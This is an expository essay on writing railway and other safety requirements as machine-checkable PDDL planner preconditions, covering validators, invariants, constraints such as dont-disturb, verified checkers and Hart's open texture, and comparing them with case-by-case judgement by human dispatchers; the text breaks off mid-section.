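# Safety Requirements as Machine-Checkable Planner Preconditions, Compared with Case-by-Case Human Judgement

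## Planners, preconditions and the two ways of deciding

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out actions ahead of time. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long's paper on the language researchers use for such descriptions, lists observation scheduling, planetary rovers, spacecraft control and logistics among the applications that drove the field in the early 2000s.

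Every action in the list has preconditions, which are statements that must be true before the planner may use the action. A safety requirement can be written as a precondition. If "the track ahead is clear" is a precondition of sending a train forward, no plan will send a train onto track that the planner's model shows as occupied. The older way to get the same protection is to have a person judge each case as it comes up. An organisation that automates part of its work has to choose between these methods or combine them, depending on which dangers each one prevents and how much safe activity it stops.

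### How a planner works

A planner works from a written description called a domain model. The model contains predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false in the model, such as "section S is clear". The state is the set of facts that are true in the model at one moment. The model lists the actions, each with its preconditions (a formula over predicates) and its effects (the facts the action makes true or false).

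In textbook notation a planning problem has four parts, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of possible facts, A the set of actions, I the facts true at the start, and G the facts that make up the goal. Each action a has three sets of facts: pre(a), its preconditions; add(a), the facts it makes true; and del(a), the facts it makes false. The planner may apply a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is among the facts in s. The new state is then

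s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

or in words, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each one's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier ones produced, and whose last state contains all of G.

The scheme comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. The robot, Shakey, rolled between rooms and pushed boxes, and its planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was complete, described each action by a name, preconditions and effects. The journal version (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives the example push(k, m, n), for pushing object k from place m to place n. The precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. A "delete list" removes those two facts from the model, and an "add list" adds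 the facts that both are now at n.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green, a colleague at the institute, worked in pure logic and needed explicit axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as one stating that moving the robot does not move the boxes. STRIPS dropped those axioms by assuming that an action changes only what its two lists mention. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this arguably their key technical contribution, but also called their treatment of the problem "vague and flawed". The assumption has a drawback for safety, because if the author of a model leaves a consequence off the lists, the planner treats the action as not having that consequence.

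When an action's precondition was false, STRIPS made the precondition a subgoal and looked for other actions that would make it true. A precondition in a planner is therefore both a restriction on when an action can be taken and a possible goal for the planner to achieve.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, later gave the field a common notation. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition that year, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. A domain file holds the predicates and actions, and a problem file holds the objects, starting facts and goal of one case. PDDL is still the de facto standard input language for planners, according to *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026).

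Under the convention in the PDDL manual, any fact missing from the initial state counts as false unless the domain declares otherwise, so the wording of a requirement can determine what happens when someone forgets to enter a fact. If an author writes the requirement as clear(S) and nobody enters the status of the track, clear(S) counts as false and the train stays put. If the author had written "not occupied(S)", the same omission would have let the train through.

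### Two trains and one section

Take a stretch of single track, section S, with a station at each end where trains can stand side by side. Train T1 waits at the west end and train T2 at the east end, and each has to get to the other side. In PDDL style the domain looks like this:

```
(define (domain single-track)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types train section)
  (:predicates
    (at-boundary ?t - train ?s - section)
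    (in ?t - train ?s - section)
    (past ?t - train ?s - section)
    (clear ?s - section))

  (:action enter
    :parameters (?t - train ?s - section)
    :precondition (and (at-boundary ?t ?s)
                       (clear ?s))
    :effect (and (in ?t ?s)
                 (not (at-boundary ?t ?s))
                 (not (clear ?s))))

  (:action exit
    :parameters (?t - train ?s - section)
    :precondition (in ?t ?s)
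    :effect (and (past ?t ?s)
                 (clear ?s)
                 (not (in ?t ?s)))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, so this one definition of enter covers every train and every section. The goal is past(T1, S) and past(T2, S). One plan that reaches it is:

| Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | at-boundary(T1, S), at-boundary(T2, S), clear(S) |
| enter(T1, S) | in(T1, S), at-boundary(T2, S) |
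| exit(T1, S) | past(T1, S), at-boundary(T2, S), clear(S) |
| enter(T2, S) | past(T1, S), in(T2, S) |
| exit(T2, S) | past(T1, S), past(T2, S), clear(S) |

Each train has to enter the section once and exit it once, and there are six ways to order those four actions with every entry before its own exit. In four of the six, both trains are in the section at the same time. The condition clear(S) rules out those four and leaves two, T1 first or T2 first. Without this condition, all six would be valid plans, because the model doesn't represent collisions and both trains would still arrive in it.

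If T1 is inside S and T2 is waiting, a STRIPS-style search treats clear(S) as a subgoal. It finds exit(T1, S), which makes clear(S) true, and puts it before T2's entry, as the modeller intended. But if the domain also had an action for resetting the track sensor, with clear(S) among its effects, the search could just as well choose that action.

Ray, Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *A Temporal Planning Framework for Disruption Aware Dynamic Route Optimization*, built a much larger model of this sort and tested it on artificial networks with up to 120 trains and 1,000 track points. Actions in the model take time, so some conditions must hold when a train sets off and others for the whole journey. The segment must be clear and accessible at the start, and the point at its far end must stay free until the train arrives. While a train is on a segment, the model marks it inaccessible from both directions.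 In their small worked example, two trains run towards each other and pass at a station with parallel platforms. The second train finishes boarding at minute 53 but stands for another 18 minutes, because the other train is using the junction ahead and the points must then switch. Ray and colleagues call such schedules collision-free by construction because the search cannot produce a plan with a conflict, though this leaves open how much the result proves about real trains.

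### The same case without the planner

Without the planner, a dispatcher (a signaller, in British usage) decides whether T2 may enter S. The dispatcher might look at the panel, call the far station to ask whether T1 has arrived with all its wagons, remember that a track gang asked for ten minutes on the line, and then give permission or hold the train.

Dispatchers also work under written rules. *Electric token block regulations* (2022), from the British rail safety and standards body RSSB, is a rule-book module for signallers on lines where a driver needs an electric token to enter the single track. *Block Working*, from the railway enthusiasts' club IRFCA, reproduces an Indian rule under which the station master "shall satisfy himself" that the train has arrived complete before sending the bell signal that closes the section.

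That phrase specifies the question, which is whether any wagon is still standing in the section, but leaves a person to judge the answer. Seeing a tail lamp on the last vehicle might be enough on most days, but in fog the station master might want to walk down the platform. So case-by-case judgement is compatible with any number of written rules, as long as no formula determines the answer.

Ray and colleagues want planners to take over decisions such as track switching, citing human error as the source of 50.77% of operational incidents on Bangladesh's railways in 2022–2023. Incident counts leave out the dangerous moves that people noticed and stopped, so they cannot show whether planners or people would make these decisions more safely.

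### Possible and permitted

The two preconditions of enter differ in kind. The condition at-boundary(T1, S) is a physical requirement, because T1 can enter S only from its boundary. The condition clear(S) is a safety rule, needed because a train can physically roll onto occupied track. PDDL joins the two with the same "and", and a planner handles a forbidden move exactly as it handles an impossible one.

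Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, but one of their own examples expresses a permission. A plan to shell an area has the precondition that no friendly unit is inside it, although the guns would fire even if one were.

The railway model of Ray and colleagues also mixes physical limits with prohibitions. A broad-gauge train cannot run on metre-gauge track, while the rule that keeps a second train off an occupied segment is a prohibition. Their predicate for a blocked track covers accidents, infrastructure failures and maintenance, so a washed-out embankment and a line closed for routine work produce the same fact in the model. Nobody can grant an exception to the width of the rails, but a person with the authority can let a slow engine onto a line under maintenance. If the model records only that a track is "blocked", the person reading the refusal cannot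 tell whether an exception is possible.

Some researchers have kept prohibitions separate from the preconditions that describe what is physically possible. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, proposed a constraint called dont-disturb that outranks the user's goal. In its example, a software agent must bring disk use below 90% without deleting any file that has no copy on tape. When a deletion would break the constraint, the planner looks for a way to avoid the violation, such as archiving the file first. If it finds none, it must leave the deletion out, and if no other plan works, the agent should refuse the request. The designer states the constraint once for all actions instead of repeating it in each action's preconditions.

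The 1998 version of PDDL had an optional field for such constraints and used the same example about files and tape, but its constraints were weaker. A plan could break a constraint partway through as long as it held again at the end. That may be enough for a file without a backup, but it doesn't protect two trains in one section, because both trains in the model have left the section by the time the plan ends. Weld and Etzioni's version has to hold after every action, so it would exclude all four colliding plans. Both versions require the agent only to avoid new violations, so neither would make it repair one that existed at the start.

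### Judging in advance and judging at the time

People judge in both arrangements, so the comparison is between judging in advance for a whole class of cases and judging each case as it comes up. With preconditions, someone decides in advance that a section must be clear before any train enters it, and decides what must be true of the track before clear(S) goes into the model. From then on, enter(t, S) may go ahead exactly when the state satisfies its preconditions. A dispatcher decides about each train at the time, with the facts of that case in front of them.

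Deciding in advance what is safe includes deciding the exceptions. In the model of Ray and colleagues, a train may move only to a free point. This rule would block every rescue, because a rescue engine has to go to the point where the disabled train is standing. Ray and colleagues therefore wrote separate dispatch actions that omit the condition but allow the engine to approach only against the disabled train's direction of travel. A dispatcher could have made the same exception for a single breakdown on the day it happened, whereas the modellers had to foresee the need for it.

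Legal scholars call this the contrast between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a court applies a phrase like "drive with reasonable care" to what a driver did. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to interpret and apply. A precondition is a rule in this sense. The dispatcher's judgement is not quite a standard, because it comes just before the act and not in a later hearing, but it likewise takes little work to write down and effort every time it is used. Judged by effort alone, a situation that recurs thousands of times in much the same form is a good candidate for encoding, and one that turns up every few years is a poor one.

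Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed its criteria are, and restates the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A precondition written in advance can contain pages of exceptions, while a dispatcher deciding case by case can use a single rule of thumb. Evidence that crude rules work badly is therefore not by itself evidence against writing rules in advance.

Many arrangements combine a machine check with a human decision. A validator, a program that checks a finished plan step by step against the domain model, can pass the plan to a person for approval. A runtime monitor checks each action just before it happens and blocks it if it breaks the written requirement. Some monitors let a person override the block, but the person at the controls cannot override a hard stop alone. A system can also apply its formulas to the cases they cover and send the rest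 to a dispatcher.

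## What a planner can check, and what the check proves

The precondition clear(S) stops a planner from putting two trains in one section, provided the planner works correctly. Planners are complicated programs, and a bug could let a forbidden plan through. A validator is much simpler and can check any finished plan against the domain model, including one a dispatcher wrote by hand.

### Checking a plan step by step

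A validator starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the current state contains all of the action's preconditions, and rejects the plan if any is missing. Otherwise, it updates the state by deleting and adding the facts listed in the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the state contains the goal.

Suppose someone proposes that T1 enters section S, T2 enters, and then both leave. The validator gets this far:

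| Step | Action | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter(T1, S) | at-boundary(T1, S) true, clear(S) true | New state: in(T1, S), at-boundary(T2, S) |
| 2 | enter(T2, S) | at-boundary(T2, S) true, clear(S) false | Plan rejected |

The plan fails at step 2 because T1's entry deleted clear(S). The validator never gets to the goal test, which the plan would have passed.

VAL is the validator that planning researchers have used most. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) reports that the tool checked several thousand plans for one planning competition. On its basic setting, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, but it can also name the failed action and list the facts that would have to change. In the train example, its advice would be to make clear(S) true. When a precondition can be met in more than one way, VAL lists all the options. The tool's web page, King's College London's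 *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives the example of Bob, who has a book worth reading but hasn't opened it. VAL's advice is to make "book-open" true or "book-is-worth-reading" false. Either change satisfies the formula, so a person has to work out which one makes sense. In the train example, clear(S) could become true because T1 leaves the section or because somebody edits the file.

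Howey and colleagues designed this advice for plans that people write. They argue that in many applications only people can do the initial planning, because some goals are political, ambiguous or secret and no planning language can express them. The person weighs those goals and drafts a plan, VAL checks the parts that the model covers, and the person revises the plan.

Timed plans need further checks. Suppose two trains are both due to enter S at exactly 10:00. clear(S) is true just before then, so each entry meets its preconditions. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives the example of two robots that pick up the same block at once and both end up holding it. The paper's definition of a valid plan forbids two actions at the same instant if one adds or deletes a fact that the other requires, or if one adds a fact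 that the other deletes. Entering S both requires and deletes clear(S), so a plan in which both trains enter at 10:00 is invalid.

Other conditions have to hold throughout an action, and testing only at the start and end can miss a violation in between. One condition in the VAL paper is t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for all t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 0.5 it is about −0.44. VAL therefore has to find where such an expression crosses zero. Howey and colleagues needed this for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar power and the lander's activities raised and lowered it. Some expressions are too complex for VAL to check. It has an option to assume that those conditions hold and continue, but a plan that passes in this mode is valid only if the unchecked conditions are true.

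### Checking is cheaper than planning

With ordinary preconditions, a validator needs one lookup per precondition and one per goal fact. The plan that sends T1 through and then T2 takes eight lookups: two for each entry, one for each exit and two for the goal. A plan for twenty trains takes eighty. A runtime monitor can make the same lookups one action at a time.

Finding a plan can be far more work. With twenty trains, the model has 61 facts, which allow 2⁶¹, or about 2.3 billion billion, combinations of true and false. This problem is easy because the trains can go in any order, but every known method takes exponentially long on some planning problems. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that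 a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The decision problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, a result restated in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

Checking a plan is usually fast, but there are exceptions. Some problems have only exponentially long plans, which take exponentially long just to read, although Wang and Abdulaziz note that plans are short in most practical cases. Checking can be even harder in richer languages. PDDL+ describes processes that run by themselves, such as a bath that fills until it floods the floor, and *Expressive Power of PDDL+* proves that no program can decide for every PDDL+ plan whether it is valid.

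For models like the single-track one, checking a plan takes less computation than finding one, so an organisation can use a planner that nobody fully understands. As long as the organisation runs only plans that the validator has accepted, a bug in the planner can waste time or produce a poor plan, but it cannot get a forbidden plan accepted.

### Proving something about every plan

Validation covers one plan at a time. To show that no plan in the model puts two trains in S, a modeller needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The modeller proves it by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start and that every action preserves it. An action preserves the condition if, whenever the condition and the action's preconditions are true before the action, the condition is true afterwards. The condition therefore holds after any number of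 actions.

The obvious candidate, "at most one train is in S", cannot be proved by induction on its own. If T1 is in S and clear(S) is also true, the condition holds, but enter(T2, S) is allowed and leads to a state with two trains in S. No plan can reach the first state from the normal start, but the proof has to exclude it explicitly.

The remedy is to prove the slightly stronger claim that n + c ≤ 1 in every reachable state, where n is the number of trains in S, and c is 1 if clear(S) is true and 0 if it is false.

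- At the start both trains are outside and the section is clear, so n = 0 and c = 1.
- For enter(t, S), the precondition gives c = 1, so n must be 0. The action puts t in S and deletes clear(S), which leaves n = 1 and c = 0.
- For exit(t, S), the precondition says that t is in S, so n = 1 and c = 0. The action takes t out and adds clear(S), which leaves n = 0 and c = 1.

Entering or leaving another section changes no fact about S. So n + c never exceeds 1, which proves that n never exceeds 1.

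The argument holds for any number of trains and for plans of any length. A modeller can also use it to identify dangerous changes. An action that resets the track sensor and makes clear(S) true, whether or not a train is there, leads from n = 1 and c = 0 to n = 1 and c = 1, so the proof fails at that action. The proof also fails at the start if the initial facts place T1 in S and also list S as clear.

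### Order, deadlines and duties to act later

A precondition applies only to the state just before an action. Many safety rules cover a longer period, such as "inspect the track within half an hour of finishing work on it". A modeller can express some of these rules by adding facts that record what has happened. If inspecting the track adds inspected(S), and entering requires inspected(S), then an inspection has to come first. Duties are harder to express this way because a precondition can only block an action, not require one. If the workers finish and nobody ever inspects the track, no precondition has been violated.

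PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, added trajectory constraints for this purpose. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, define them over the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that a plan produces, where state sᵢ begins at time tᵢ. Applied to the railway, with times in minutes, the main kinds look like this:

| Requirement | Formula | True of a plan if |
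|---|---|---|
| Never two trains in S | `(always (not (and (in T1 S) (in T2 S))))` | the condition holds in every state |
| Order: inspect before T1 enters | `(sometime-before (in T1 S) (inspected S))` | for each sᵢ with T1 in S, an earlier sⱼ has S inspected |
| Deadline: T1 through within an hour | `(within 60 (past T1 S))` | some sᵢ has T1 past S, and tᵢ ≤ 60 |
| Duty: inspect after work | `(sometime-after (work-done S) (inspected S))` | for each sᵢ with the work done, sᵢ or a later state has S inspected |
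| Duty with a deadline | `(always-within 30 (work-done S) (inspected S))` | as for the duty, and the inspected state sⱼ has tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ 30 |

These definitions test whether a fact is true, however long ago it became true. If inspected(S) is still true from last month when the workers finish, the plan already satisfies the duty to inspect after work. To get the intended meaning, the modeller has to make the start of work delete inspected(S). The order formula has a similar gap, because any earlier inspection satisfies it, even one that the work has since made out of date. One of Gerevini and Long's examples requires a planetary rover with low energy to be at its recharging point within 10 time units. The rover could drive there and leave without charging, and they suggest a further operator, for a later version, that would keep it there until it has recharged.

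PDDL3 does not allow these operators inside preconditions, but an author can put them in a separate field of the domain model. Gerevini and Long intend this field partly for "safety conditions" and legal rules, as opposed to physical limits. With the always formula in that field, a planner would reject all four colliding plans even if nobody had thought of clear(S). However, planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, rates planners' support for constraints as medium and the use of constraints as low.

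An author can also label a condition as a preference, which lets the planner break it and take a penalty. Suppose that skipping an inspection adds 10 penalty points and each minute of delay adds 1. If the inspection takes 15 minutes, the plan with the lowest total penalty skips it. A preference in a precondition never blocks an action, because it counts as satisfied in every state. A safety requirement that must always hold therefore has to be a hard constraint or carry a penalty larger than the total penalty the planner could avoid by breaking it.

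### Constraints that outrank the goal

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint resembles always, but it compares each later state with the initial one. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of replacing the variables in C with objects,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

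where ⊨ means "makes true". For the disk-cleaning agent, C is written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file), so everything that starts out as a file must either stay one or have a copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni point out that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because each forbids only new violations. An agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

They paired dont-disturb with a weaker constraint, restore, for things an agent may disturb as long as it tidies up afterwards. With G for the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

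if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The restore constraint applies only to the final state Wₙ, and the agent is excused if the goal itself requires the opposite. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, but then has to compress them again. So dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore. Weld and Etzioni wanted a broader exception than the formula gives, one that also excuses an agent when the only available way to reach the goal leaves a file uncompressed. Their planning procedure allows this because it first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any that it cannot achieve. However, it can also leave a mess unnecessarily if it chooses an irreversible action in the first phase when a tidier one would have worked.

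The planner enforces dont-disturb while building the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each effect E with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which E would break C. An effect that makes P false breaks P ∨ Q only if Q is false too, so violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q. For the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file, the result is "paper.tex is not on tape". Unless the result is "false", the planner has to choose one of four responses. The table applies these responses to the deletion and to T2's entry in a version of the railway model that replaces clear(S) with the constraint dont-disturb(¬in(T1, S) ∨ ¬in(T2, S)).

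| Response | What the planner does | Deleting paper.tex | Sending T2 into S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Impossible: the file exists at the start | Impossible: T2 starts outside |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only under some condition, makes that condition false | Impossible: the command always deletes | Impossible: entering always puts T2 in S |
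| Evade | Makes sure that the violation condition is false after the action | Copies the file to tape first | Makes sure that T1 is out of S |
| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another way | Frees space some other way | Keeps T2 outside |

Evasion can put the trains in the same order that clear(S) enforced, although this constraint specifies only the collision, not how to avoid it.

The test is fast. Each call to violation takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of terms in the constraint. In the version of the railway model without clear(S), entering a section changes two facts and the constraint has two terms, so a call needs about four comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner fewer options to explore, but a safe plan may be much longer than an unsafe one, and a planner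 searching for a safe plan might never stop.

Weld and Etzioni chose this design over richer ones because it requires less computation. An agent with a numerical measure of harm would have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case would compare every possible plan. Proving each action harmless in a general logic of time would be intractable. The strict ranking prevents the agent from accepting a trivial harm for a large benefit unless whoever wrote C foresaw the exception. Weld and Etzioni left such trade-offs as an open question.

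The method also makes the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the only cause of change. It further assumes that each action is indivisible, has entirely predictable effects, and comes with a description that lists every fact it changes. On a railway, the agent is not the only cause of change, because drivers, track workers and the weather constantly change things without the planner.

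Asimov's law also forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered covering this by adding an argument to each constraint to specify whose violations the agent should prevent, either a named person's or everyone's. But the agent would not know what other people were trying to do, and might tidy up while they were still working. Users would probably find this "extremely annoying", and the agent might neglect useful work to watch for dangers.

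### Bugs in validators

A validator can only replace trust in the planner if the validator itself is correct. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that the plan validator VAL can mistake one fact for another. If a model has objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, VAL accepts the fact (P O AOB) where an action requires (P OA OB), because both pairs of names run together as OAOB. They used this flaw to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 benchmark problems. The name confusion had not shown up in any of the competition benchmarks, so years of successful use did not prove VAL correct.

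Their alternative was a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and then proved that their efficient validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well-formed and the plan meets that definition. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can realistically read it. The validator ran at speeds comparable to VAL's, although verified software is often slow. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) did the same for actions that take time.

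Users must still trust the parser, which reads the model from a file, and the command line that displays the result, because Abdulaziz and Lammich did not verify either. A person also has to judge whether the 50 lines define a valid plan correctly. To make a mistake in that definition less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that it has several properties any sensible definition should have.

### Proving that no plan exists

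A bug can also make a planner report that no plan exists when one does. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz compared a leading planner with a verified one and found that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed. If an operator believes such a report, a request that would have been safe is refused, which is called a false block.

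Anyone can check a plan by running through its steps, but showing that no plan exists takes a different kind of evidence. In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed using a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no goal state, and that no action can leave. Every sequence of actions from the initial state stays inside this set, so none reaches the goal. They illustrate this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a person pushes boxes around a warehouse but cannot pull them. Once a box is against an outer wall, it can only slide along that wall, so it can never reach a goal position elsewhere.

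The argument is the same induction as in the proof about trains. A safety reviewer could give the planner the accident itself as a goal, in(T1, S) and in(T2, S), and ask for a plan. The states with n + c ≤ 1 include the start, include no state with both trains in S, and allow no action to lead out of them, so they certify that the model contains no route to the accident. With two trains the certificate needs just three clauses:

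(¬clear(S) ∨ ¬in(T1, S)) ∧ (¬clear(S) ∨ ¬in(T2, S)) ∧ (¬in(T1, S) ∨ ¬in(T2, S))

A program can check a formula of this kind, with at most two terms per clause, in polynomial time.

Eriksson and colleagues tested certificates on a collection of unsolvable problems, with limits of 30 minutes for the planner and four hours for the checker. With one search method, the planner found 212 problems unsolvable. It produced certificates for 136 of them when asked to, and the checker confirmed 123 within its limits. With another method, the planner found 223 problems unsolvable and produced certificates for 191, of which the checker confirmed 155. The checker therefore independently confirmed 58% of the refusals with the first method and 70% with the second. For the rest, an operator would have had to trust the planner.

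Better programs might raise those shares, but some certificates will probably always be too long to use. Wang and Abdulaziz explain that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. For timed plans, they translated the planning problem into a network of state machines with clocks, for which efficient search programs and a verified certificate checker already existed. They proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, so a certificate for the translated problem also applies to the original.

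Certificate checkers can have bugs too. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) describes one in Helve, a checker for a later certificate system by the same Basel group. One rule requires the checker to test whether one set of actions is contained in another. Helve loaded the second set twice and compared it with itself, so the test always succeeded. In theory, the bug allows a false proof of unsolvability for any problem whose initial state is not already a goal. Helve rejects the simplest version of that proof for other reasons, but it can accept a modified version on particular problems. Nicodemus found the bug while writing a verified replacement, which cannot yet check real certificates because parts of it are missing.

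### The guarantee and the record

When a correct validator accepts a plan, it proves that every precondition will be true when its action begins and that the goal will be true at the end, provided that the initial facts are true of the world, each action changes the world exactly as its effects list describes, and nothing else changes those facts in the meantime. An invariant proof gives the same kind of guarantee for all plans at once. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating plans with exogenous events*, call a plan valid "with respect to the domain model", and they extend the model to include events that the planner does not control, which relaxes the last condition. The check still covers only events that the model's author has described, and it cannot reveal an error in the model or a harm that the model omits.

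Besides the guarantee, a check leaves a record of why it allowed or refused each action. In the rejected plan for the two trains, the record can show that the check refused enter(T2, S) because T1's entry had made the condition clear(S) false. Someone who disagrees can then dispute either the formula or the fact. An accepted plan leaves a similar record, so after an accident an investigator could see which facts the system relied on when it let T2 in. VAL can produce a formal, step-by-step report of a whole run.

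How precisely an operator can trace a refusal depends on the tool. When a precondition fails, the verified validator reports "Precondition not satisfied" without naming the part that failed, and VAL on its basic setting reports less. An organisation that wants traceable refusals has to include them in the system's specification.

A validator also gives the same answer for the same model, initial facts and plan, regardless of who submits the plan or when, as long as the program and its settings stay the same. VAL treats actions less than 0.01 time units apart as simultaneous unless the user chooses another value, so a plan can pass under one setting and fail under another. Different programs can also disagree, because the planning languages leave some points ambiguous. Consistent answers can still be wrong. A badly written precondition causes the same error in every case it covers until someone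 corrects it, although a single correction then applies to all of them.

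## Turning a written requirement into a precondition

Safety requirements usually start as sentences in a rule book, but a validator can only check formulas. Suppose a railway has the rule "do not admit a train unless the line is safe". To turn that sentence into a precondition of the action `enter`, somebody has to settle several questions that it leaves open.

### From a sentence to a formula

The author starts by choosing predicates. "Safe" could mean safe from a collision, a broken rail, floodwater or hitting a track worker, and each danger needs its own predicate. Suppose the author picks clear(S) for other trains, workers-off(S) for people on the track, and a number, hours-since-inspection(S), for the condition of the rails. Flooding gets no predicate, perhaps because the line has never flooded. Leaving it out is a policy choice about which risks the railway accepts. The finished formula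 lists only the included dangers, so a reader can't tell whether the author accepted the risk of flooding or never thought of it.

The author must also decide what "the line" and "a train" cover. A train that overruns the signal at the far end of S ends up on the track beyond, so a cautious author might require that track to be clear as well. An excavator that can run on rails may or may not count as a train. If nobody declares it as one, the model cannot represent that it is occupying S. Such gaps seem to be common when people formalise rules. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for translating sentences into temporal logic, reports that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle in formalising driving law.

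The author then sets the thresholds, and might require an inspection within the last 24 hours. A 12-hour limit would catch some broken rails sooner but double the number of inspections and hold up more trains. The formula doesn't show whether the 24 came from a study of how fast cracks grow or from the length of the inspectors' shifts.

The author can now write the precondition:

```
:precondition (and (at-boundary ?t ?s)
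                   (clear ?s)
                   (workers-off ?s)
                   (<= (hours-since-inspection ?s) 24))
```

The word "and" is another policy choice, because one failed condition blocks the train however good the others are. A dispatcher might accept a 25-hour-old inspection if the train goes at walking pace, but this formula doesn't allow that trade-off. The formula also uses the starting value of hours-since-inspection for every check unless the model increases it as the plan goes on. If that value is 22, a train that enters four hours into the plan will pass, although the inspection is by then 26 hours old.

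When software cannot check conditions, someone must choose how to write a conditional rule without them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into access rules for computer systems. The researchers loaded the rules into the Policy Machine, a program from the US standards institute NIST that decides access requests but cannot check conditions. Their first export therefore granted every conditional permission at all times, which gave more access than the policy stated for 98 of 715 permissions. A stricter export refused 23 test requests that the first had granted. With both exports, the Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the researchers had worked out the expected answers from the exported rules. The test therefore showed that the program followed its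 rules, but not which export was closer to the policy.

To test the railway formula against the original sentence, the author needs cases in which a person has decided the right answer independently:

| Case | Experienced dispatcher | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section empty, no workers, inspected 3 hours ago | Admits the train | Allows | Agreement |
| Same, but inspected 25 hours ago in dry weather | Admits it at low speed | Refuses | False block |
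| Inspected 2 hours ago, but a storm has since brought down a tree | Holds the train | Allows | Missed hazard |
| Disabled train in the section, rescue engine waiting | Admits the engine with precautions | Refuses | False block |

The author can fix the third case by adding a predicate for storms since the last inspection, though this would cause more delays in bad weather. But somebody chose these four cases and the dispatcher whose answers count as right, and the finished precondition doesn't record either choice. Another dispatcher might have held the train in the second case, and the formula's refusal would then have counted as a success.

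### Words that resist a formula

An author who has overlooked fallen trees can add them. Words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" are harder, because people who use them often haven't decided exactly what they cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this problem "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether a child may drive an electric toy car there.

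Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers can't remove all such doubts beforehand. They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so they haven't decided what they want in the unforeseen ones. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had never had to weigh quiet against a child's enjoyment before the toy car turned up. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance would give them certainty, but they would be deciding some future cases blindly. Hart thought that in some areas the cases vary so much that lawmakers do better to set a broad standard, such as due care, and leave others to apply it.

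Suppose the railway's rule book requires "adequate time" for track workers to get clear before a train enters. An author can encode this as a number, a list or a predicate that a person sets.

A fixed time, such as ten minutes, is easy to check, and everyone knows it in advance. But ten minutes is too long for two people with a hand lamp and may be too short for a gang with a heavy trolley. Raising it to twenty minutes protects the gang but creates more false blocks for everyone else.

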